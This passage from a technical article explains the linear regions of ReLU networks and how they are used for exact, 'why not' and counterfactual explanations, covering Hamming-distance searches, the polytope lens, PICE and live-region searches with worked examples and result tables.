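A second layer cuts some of these regions into more pieces than others. In the five-neuron network, the second layer receives only zeros where all three first-layer neurons are off, so it can't cut that region. Where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, the boundaries of neurons 4 and 5 cross and cut the region into four. The second layer increases the total number of regions from seven to 14.

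In the trained networks that Gaines and Bi mapped, each added layer multiplied the number of regions by a smaller factor than the previous layer had. Networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer averaged 2,517 regions with one layer, about 42,000 with two, 223,000 with three and 624,000 with four.

The formula for one layer assumes typical weights. For arbitrary weights, Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region that they compared. For deeper networks, even estimating the number of regions roughly can be intractable.

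A straight path through the input space crosses far fewer regions than the whole space contains. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random MNIST digit, in a network with three layers of 32 neurons. The average count per line stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, throughout training.

### How many data points share a region

A region with few inputs would matter less if most real inputs fell into a handful of large regions. They did in the small, constrained networks of the OpenBox experiments, but larger networks behave very differently.

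He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, used a "redundancy ratio" to measure how often examples share a region. If n examples fall into m regions, the ratio is (n − m)/n, so it is zero when every example has a region to itself. It was close to zero for almost every trained network they tested on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exceptions were narrow networks. For networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the ratio fell from near 1 to almost zero as the layer widened.

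The ratio was above 0.8 for random points, which suggests that training makes regions smaller near the data. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because He and colleagues drew the random points from a ball of radius 1, and even an image with only two fully white pixels lies outside that ball. The random points were therefore closer together than the images, which made them more likely to share regions.

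In a wide network, an exact explanation of one training example may apply to no other training example. Sudjianto and colleagues call regions with a single example a "critical issue" for networks with more parameters than necessary. One example isn't enough to confirm that the coefficients of a region's formula are sensible.

One remedy is to merge connected regions whose formulas have similar coefficients, and to attach regions with one example, or with examples of only one class, to a nearby region with more data. The merged model is simpler, with fewer formulas that each cover more cases. However, it no longer matches the original network exactly, so an explanation based on it describes the merged model rather than the original network.

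### Exact rules that cover several regions

A wider explanation can still be exact. In every region, the five-neuron network chooses A whenever x1 is greater than 2.75. When both inputs range from 0 to 10, the network chooses A on an area of about 76.9, and this rule covers 72.5 of it, or 94%. The rule also explains the decision at (3, 1.5) with one inequality instead of three.

The rule guarantees the decision but not the scores, which follow different formulas in the seven regions it crosses. It is also harder to establish than the explanation for one region, which needs only the network's weights and one input. Establishing the rule means checking it in every region it touches, which verification tools can do for small networks.

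No single H-representation or V-representation can describe every input that leads to A, because those inputs don't form a convex set. The network outputs A at (1.6, 1) and at (2.5, 4.5), but B at their midpoint, (2.05, 2.75). An exact description needs several polytopes. A simple rule such as x1 > 2.75 leaves out some of the inputs that lead to A.

### The polytope lens

Another response is to study groups of regions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose that a feature (something a network has learned to recognise) corresponds to a group of nearby polytopes with similar formulas. Two neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of only one neuron, so their formulas should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The paper's polytopes mostly divide the space of a hidden layer's outputs, not the space of raw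 inputs.

Black and colleagues wanted an alternative to describing networks by single neurons or by directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. Describing a layer's outputs by their direction ignores their size, but scaling them up can switch later neurons on or off and change the network's prediction.

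They tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and versions of GPT-2, a language model:

- **Small groups of polytopes should have one meaning.** A clustering program grouped similar hidden-layer outputs, and most groups had a recognisable theme, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the on/off patterns also worked. For example, one group contained "http" and "https". However, many directions that a standard method found in the same layers also had a single meaning, so the results don't show that polytopes are necessary.
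- **Boundaries should be denser between classes than within them.** Black and colleagues divided the number of neurons that differed between two images by the distance between the images' hidden-layer outputs. In the trained image classifier, this density was slightly higher for images of different classes, and the gap widened in later layers. An untrained network showed no such gap.
- **Predictions should change where boundaries are dense.** The evidence supported this only in part. Scaling a hidden-layer output down led through a dense shell of boundaries, but scaling it up often changed the prediction where there were few boundaries.

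He and colleagues' results also suggest that similar on/off patterns have similar meanings. A nearest-neighbour method that used only these patterns from five image classifiers identified MNIST digits with 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy.

The groups cover more inputs than single polytopes, but nothing guarantees that every input in a group leads to the same decision. Someone also has to look at examples from a group to decide what it means. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, co-author Lee Sharkey adds that one group may combine several features, which clustering can't separate. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function, so its polytopes have blurred edges. Black and colleagues say they are "not sure" whether the gains justify the extra complexity.

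### "Why not" explanations within one region

A "why not" explanation addresses why the network didn't choose a particular class. Woods and colleagues first check whether the network chooses that class anywhere in the input's linear region. They combine the inequalities that define the region with those that give the class the highest score, and use a linear program to test whether any point satisfies them all.

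For the input (3, 1.5), the alternative to A is B, which the network outputs at (2, 2) in the same linear region. The single inequality x1 − x2 > 0.5 therefore explains why the network outputs A rather than B. At this input, the difference is 1.5.

With two classes, reversing this inequality while staying in the region changes the decision from A to its rival B. If there are more classes, a third may score higher than both, even where B scores higher than A. A complete answer would then need the inequalities that make B score higher than every other class.

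### Searching other activation patterns

If the rival can't win in the input's own region, Woods and colleagues search other activation patterns in order of Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons whose states differ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a Hamming distance of 1.
2. List every pattern at that distance from the input's pattern.
3. For each pattern, build the inequalities of its region and add those that make the rival win.
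4. Use a linear program to test whether any point satisfies the combined list.
5. If one does, stop and report the inequalities of the neurons whose states differ, as they appear in both regions.
6. If no pattern at this distance works, increase the distance by 1 and return to step 2.

There are 2^n patterns for n neurons, and in the worst case the search tests them all. The control policy with 128 hidden neurons has 128 patterns at distance 1, 8,128 at distance 2, 341,376 at distance 3, more than 10 million at distance 4, and about 3.4 × 10^38 in total. Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop early in practice, since it needs only one region where the network can choose the rival, but they report no running times. If the network never chooses the rival, the search as printed never stops, because it has no rule to end it when the distance exceeds n.

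The input (6, 0.5) shows how the search works. Its pattern is 10111, and the scores are A = 14 and B = 7. B can't win anywhere in this region, so the search flips each neuron in turn:

| Neuron flipped | New pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00111 | No such region |
| 2 | 11111 | B wins in part of the region |
| 3 | 10011 | A wins everywhere |
| 4 | 10101 | No such region |
| 5 | 10110 | No such region |

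The search finds B after flipping neuron 2. Its output shows that x2 is at most 1 in the original region and at least 1 in the new one.

### What the search gets wrong

Only an inequality that forms a facet of a region leads to a neighbouring region, as in Gaines and Bi's algorithm. Woods and colleagues write that flipping any bit of a pattern gives an adjacent polytope, but three of the five flips in the table give patterns that never occur. Turning neuron 3 on in the region around (3, 1.5) also gives such a pattern, because it would require x1 + x2 to be at least 6, while neuron 4 could stay off only if the sum were at most 5.5.

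A better search would cross only facets, as RPM does. In the control policy, an average region has at most 16 neighbours, so two crossings typically reach a few hundred regions at most, compared with thousands of patterns at distance 2. Woods and colleagues cite RPM, but their printed algorithm lists every pattern.

**The reported inequalities can be misleading.** At (6, 0.5), x1 is too high for the network to choose B, but the explanation amounts to "not B, because x2 is at most 1". No value of x2 makes the network choose B while x1 is 6. In both regions, A's lead over B is 3x1 + x2 − 11.5, so raising x2 above 1 increases the lead. B wins in the new region only if 3x1 + x2 is below 11.5, a condition the procedure uses in its test but leaves out of the explanation.

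Flipping one neuron can also change the inequalities of neurons in later layers. If neuron 2 turns off in the region around (3, 1.5), neuron 4's inequality changes from x1 + x2 ≤ 5 to x1 ≤ 4. Neuron 4 is off in both regions, so the procedure doesn't report this change. Woods and colleagues call the result "minimally complete" because it lists the fewest constraints that distinguish the two classes, but these examples show that it can omit the constraint that matters most. Reporting the whole pruned list for the rival's part of the new region would solve both problems but make the explanation longer.

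**The nearest pattern may not contain the nearest input.** The closest point to (6, 0.5) where B ties with A is (2.75, 2.25), at a distance of 3.69. The search stops in a different region, one neuron flip away, where the closest tie is at (2.75, 3.25), a distance of 4.26. Reaching any region containing the nearer point takes two flips. Hamming distance counts the flipped neurons regardless of how far each neuron's boundary is from the input.

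Hamming distance can also understate how many boundaries lie between two regions. A path may cross a bent boundary twice, leaving that neuron in the same state at both ends. Gaines and Bi recommend counting the crossings on the shortest path between the regions instead. They estimate that in a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the two regions farthest apart are about 71 crossings from each other, although there are about 5 million regions. The true number may be lower, because the same method gives 23 crossings for a single layer of 16 neurons, where a straight line makes at most 16, one per boundary.

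### Vertices for two decisions

In the vertex form, a "why not" explanation consists of two sets of extreme inputs, one for the actual decision and one for the rival. For (3, 1.5), both sets come from the same linear region:

- A wins in the triangle with vertices (1.5, 1), (4, 1) and (2.75, 2.25).
- B wins in the five-sided figure with vertices (1, 1), (1.5, 1), (2.75, 2.25), (1.5, 3.5) and (1, 3).

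The vertices correct the misleading explanation for (6, 0.5). The part of the new region where B wins is a triangle with vertices (2, 4), (2.75, 3.25) and (2.375, 4.375). All three have x1 of at most 2.75, so x1 would have to fall from 6 to 2.75 or less to reach the triangle.

Woods and colleagues would present the two sets as input ranges, which can overlap. In the region around (3, 1.5), A's ranges are 1.5 to 4 for x1 and 1 to 2.25 for x2, while B's are 1 to 2.75 for x1 and 1 to 3.5 for x2. The network chooses A at (2.5, 1.5), but that input is within both sets of ranges, so the ranges can't explain why the network didn't choose B.

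The search doesn't need vertices, because a linear program can test each candidate region. A program has to compute vertices only for the two polytopes in the final explanation. With eight inputs, those two polytopes could still have several hundred vertices, which would give a person several thousand numbers to read.

### Finding the nearest input with another decision

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one input, as close as possible to the original, for which the decision changes. Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, find the closest such input exactly, in four steps:

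1. Find every activation pattern that occurs. The program sets the neurons' states one at a time and abandons a partial pattern as soon as no point satisfies its inequalities, which rules out every pattern that contains it.
2. Cut each linear region along the decision boundary, so that every piece has one decision.
3. Keep the pieces with the desired decision.
4. Find the point in these pieces that is closest to the original input.

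If the network makes more than one decision, PICE provably finds the closest point, which lies on the decision boundary, where the scores tie. For (6, 0.5), it would find (2.75, 2.25) rather than the more distant point in the region where the Hamming search stops.

The experiments used four financial and census data sets: Adult (incomes), HELOC (home-equity credit), Lending Club and German Credit. Each network had only 21 hidden neurons, in three layers of seven. The table compares average results on two of the data sets. It includes two faster variants and a widely used method by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that searches by numerical optimisation.

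| Method | Adult: distance | Adult: seconds | Lending Club: distance | Lending Club: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE, all regions | 0.064 | 64 | 0.015 | 42 |
| PICE, regions containing data | 0.064 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| PICE, sampled regions | 0.51 | 0.71 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

PICE found much closer counterfactuals than the older method, but it took about a minute even for these tiny networks. The "Fast" variant samples points around the input and searches only the regions that contain them. It was about 60 to 90 times as fast as the full method, but its counterfactuals were about eight times as far from the input on Adult and about 300 times as far on Lending Club.

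Villani and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that sampling finds every region, and therefore the closest point. The bound is hard to use because it depends on the volume of the smallest region, which a user usually won't know. It also assumes the samples are spread evenly over a large box, while the Fast variant concentrates them around the input.

Searching only the regions that contain data was about as fast as sampling, and its average distances matched those of the full search.

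The closest input that changes the decision may not be the most useful explanation. On Lending Club, PICE changed an average of 64 features, most of which a loan applicant would find hard to act on together. A variant that limits the changes altered about three features, but its counterfactuals were much farther from the original inputs, and it found a valid one in only 87% of cases. Small changes to a counterfactual exactly on the decision boundary can also undo the new decision. In a test on Adult, only about half the points sampled near PICE's counterfactuals still had the new decision. Another variant raised this share to 99% by moving the counterfactual slightly beyond the boundary.

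Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, extended the search of regions containing data to much larger networks. They call a region "live" if it contains at least one data point with the desired decision. Their method ranks the data points by distance from the input, selects the regions containing the closest ones and solves a small optimisation problem in each. In the main experiments, it searched five regions.

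The experiments used networks with six layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons and 20 inputs from each of three data sets. With a limit of 60 seconds per input, a standard search over all regions returned only poor solutions for the smallest networks and none for the larger ones. The live search took less than a second for the smallest networks and 15 to 19 seconds for the largest, which had 1,200 neurons. On Adult, its solutions for the smallest network were an average distance of 0.36 from the input, compared with 0.50 for the closest data point with the desired decision.

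The live search covers only regions that contain data, so it can miss the closest counterfactual. Tsiourvas and colleagues consider this restriction an advantage because an input near real data is more likely to describe a realistic change. In a wide network, though, nearly every data point may have its own region, so the search covers only the surroundings of a few known cases.
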